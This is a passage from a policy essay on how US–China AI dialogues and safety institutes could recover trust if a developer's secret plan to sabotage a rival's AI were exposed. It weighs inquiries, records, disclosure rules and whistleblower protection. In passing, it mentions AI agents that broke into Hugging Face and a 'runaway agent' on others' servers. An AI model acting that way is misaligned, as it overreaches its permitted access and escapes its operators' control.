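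Honest hosts therefore have a reason to say exactly what they did wrong. If they never asked participants about their ties to developers, they can apologise for that lapse and correct it, much as NIST did after the back door. They should deny only claims they have checked. A participant who knew of the plan and hid it has shown a lack of integrity, and the other side is unlikely to accept him again even if he apologises.

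### What each measure would prove and cost

An independent inquiry with Chinese and American members could establish the most, because each side would see the evidence for itself. It would need the planners' messages and the list of people who received reports from the meetings. A dialogue's hosts can't compel a company to hand these over, and an American developer would be very unlikely to let a Chinese investigator read its internal messages. Investigators from a third country could read the files instead, while members from both sides set the questions and reviewed the answers. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate on its premises after its agents broke into Hugging Face, though it did not have to admit anyone from a rival country. An inquiry would also take months, and the dialogue would probably do little else in that time.

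Published agendas and records are easier to produce. Participants from the other side can check them against their own notes, which they can't do with an unrecorded conversation at dinner. But a scientist who expects her words to be published will speak less candidly about her laboratory's problems. Full records could even reveal the response times that someone planning an intervention wanted to know. Hosts could limit these problems by publishing only the agendas and leaving detailed notes with a third party, who would open them only for an agreed inquiry. Participants would still be somewhat more careful than if nobody took notes.

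A declaration of interests would list a participant's ties to developers, such as employment or a shared donor. The other side can check jobs and grants against public records, but shareholdings and informal advice are harder to find. A recusal rule would require participants with ties to leave for certain subjects. An employee of a developer, for example, might sit out a session on how laboratories detect tampered training data. The group would then lose an expert where one may be most useful, and some people will refuse to reveal their finances. Declarations also can't show whether anyone knew of a secret plan. Their main benefit is that the other side can learn of innocent ties before a newspaper reports them.

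An institute can limit what its staff share without trusting anyone. If staff never describe its security practice, the institute doesn't need to check who is listening. In the earlier example, leaving out that subject reduced the benefit by a fifth and removed most of the possible loss. Kimmel recommends that the official US–China dialogue begin with low-cost information sharing and work up to closer cooperation, which fits Kydd's advice to build trust on smaller stakes first. The limits don't protect hosts from an accusation that someone broke them, as the American weapons laboratories discovered.

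Separation from developers would mean taking none of their money and inviting none of their staff. Accounts and participant lists can show whether hosts have done this, although people could dispute whether money from a donor with shares in a developer counts. A strict rule about donors' investments could leave some dialogues without funding. Separation removes the most obvious link between a dialogue and anyone planning an intervention, but it also deprives the dialogue of expertise, as described earlier.

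Giving a dialogue new hosts is a visible change, but it achieves little if the same people run it under another name. If those people do leave, the dialogue loses relationships they built over years. UNMOVIC similarly lost experience when it replaced UNSCOM in Iraq.

Developers could also commit not to plan or prepare attacks on other parties' AI, but such promises can fail. During Xi's 2015 state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed not to steal business secrets online with the intent of giving their companies an advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". A developer's promise would be easier to check if it named specific acts, such as entering a rival's systems without permission or building a copy of its network to practise attacks on.

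The renunciation would also need a penalty for breaking it and a safe way for employees to report a breach to someone outside the company. Suppose that 50 people know of a plan and that each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 2 per cent, the figure rises to about 64 per cent. An honest developer would lose little by granting this protection, while one with a secret plan would be taking a serious risk, so the protection is a better signal of honesty than the promise. However, the renunciation might require a company to turn down some government work on cyberattacks, and might make it hesitate to stop its own runaway agent on someone else's servers. The company's promise also would not bind its government.

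### Recovery by degree of involvement

The table below applies these measures to the four degrees of involvement. It is reasoning from the earlier cases and figures, not a forecast.

| Degree of involvement | Likely first response | Measures that could work | When a new channel would be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link | Questions from the other side, perhaps a short pause on a ministry's orders | Declarations of interests, names of funders, published agendas | Almost never |
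| A participant's employer held the plan | A demand that the company's staff stay away and that it say who read their reports | Recusal, separation from the company, a check of who received the reports | If the company paid for the dialogue or helped to run it |
| A participant knew of the plan | Suspension, and a demand for the participant's messages | His permanent removal, a joint inquiry, tighter limits on what people share | If he chose the subjects or the guests, or if the hosts knew and kept quiet |
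| Someone used the dialogue for the plan | Withdrawal, and investigations in both countries | A full account of what the planners learned, so that laboratories can repair their defences | In nearly every case |

If a dialogue had no link to the plan, its hosts would most need to show this quickly, because suspicion can spread to an uninvolved dialogue as it did to Pakistan's polio campaign. Hosts who could send a complete list of participants and funders the same day would have a better chance of avoiding suspicion than hosts who first had to ask everyone about their ties.

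If a participant's employer had the secret plan, the dialogue's future would depend largely on that company. The hosts can exclude its staff, but only the company can show who opened the trip reports they wrote. If it refuses, an institute would have to decide whether the company was protecting the planners or only being legally cautious. The dialogue should probably continue if it can do so without the company's money or people, since starting a new one would lose relationships that had nothing to do with the plan.

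Whether to close a dialogue is harder to decide if a participant knew about the plan. A retired official who kept quiet about it has deceived his colleagues, but those colleagues may have done years of useful work together. If an inquiry found that he had acted alone and passed nothing on, the others could continue without him. Closing would be better if he had picked the topics, because the other side would then have to reconsider every question on every agenda. It would also be better if the hosts had known, since their offer to reform would come from people who took part in the deception.

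If it were proved that someone had used the dialogue for the plan, little trust in it could be recovered. On the earlier figures, the probability that the dialogue was a cover for the plan would be about 97 per cent after such news. It would still be about 89 per cent if the hosts opened their files, again assuming that honest hosts are four times as likely as dishonest ones to do so. The hosts should still tell the victims everything the planners had learned. A laboratory that knew someone had passed on its response time could change its procedures, even if it never spoke to the hosts again.

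A new dialogue would face some of the same suspicion. Suppose a Chinese institute thought there was a 25 per cent chance that the dialogue was a cover. If the highest chance it would tolerate was 20 per cent for a dialogue on all subjects and 40 per cent for one that excluded security practice, it would turn down the first but accept the second. The founders would therefore do better to begin with red lines and published methods, and add more sensitive subjects after several uneventful years.

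Safety institutes have fewer choices. If an evaluator knew of a developer's plan, her institute could remove her and open its correspondence with the company to allies. If the plan were the government's, any new institute would still be tied to that government. The Network could move the coordinator's role to another member and stop joint cyber tests, while a Chinese counterpart could limit its exchanges to warnings about accidents. Even those warnings might not get through. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the Chinese military did not connect a call from the American defence secretary on a crisis line.

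### What has to exist before an exposure

Several of these measures would be of little use if hosts adopted them only after the news broke. Hosts can't reconstruct a reliable record of a meeting from two years earlier, and an institute can't take back what it has already told a planner. A declaration that a participant signed before the plan became known is also much more convincing than one signed afterwards with a lawyer's help. While relations are still reasonably good, hosts on both sides should therefore keep records and participant lists, collect declarations of interests, set limits on sensitive subjects and agree how trip reports may circulate.

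They should also agree in advance who would run an inquiry and what files it could see. Before an exposure, neither side knows which of them the inquiry would embarrass, so both have reason to want fair rules. Afterwards, any proposed investigator would seem to favor one side. A developer should also renounce any plan for unilateral intervention before it is exposed, because once newspapers had printed the plan, the company would be giving up something it could probably no longer carry out. Choosing new hosts and separating from a guilty company can wait, because both depend on who was involved.

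Talks between governments have not yet produced a text that could contain a mutual promise against sabotage. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

Some existing dialogues have already published parts of what recovery would require. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* says that the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings and that the two sides met in neutral countries. A neutral venue keeps either government from controlling the building, but each could still question its own delegates afterwards. The two teams also began a public glossary comparing definitions their governments had already published, which is useful and reveals no secrets. But Brookings adds that the teams deliberately worked with discretion, so outsiders would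 have to rely on the participants for most of what happened in the meetings.

The Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, publishes its rule against taking money from corporate AI labs and the names of those who sign its statements. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations publishes both delegation lists for its digital economy dialogue. These practices would help establish who attended and who paid, but not who knew of a plan or where reports went. The organisers may have private rules on recusal, records or inquiries. Such rules could guide their staff but could not reassure a rival who had never seen them. The CIA's promise about vaccination could not reassure outsiders either while it was secret.
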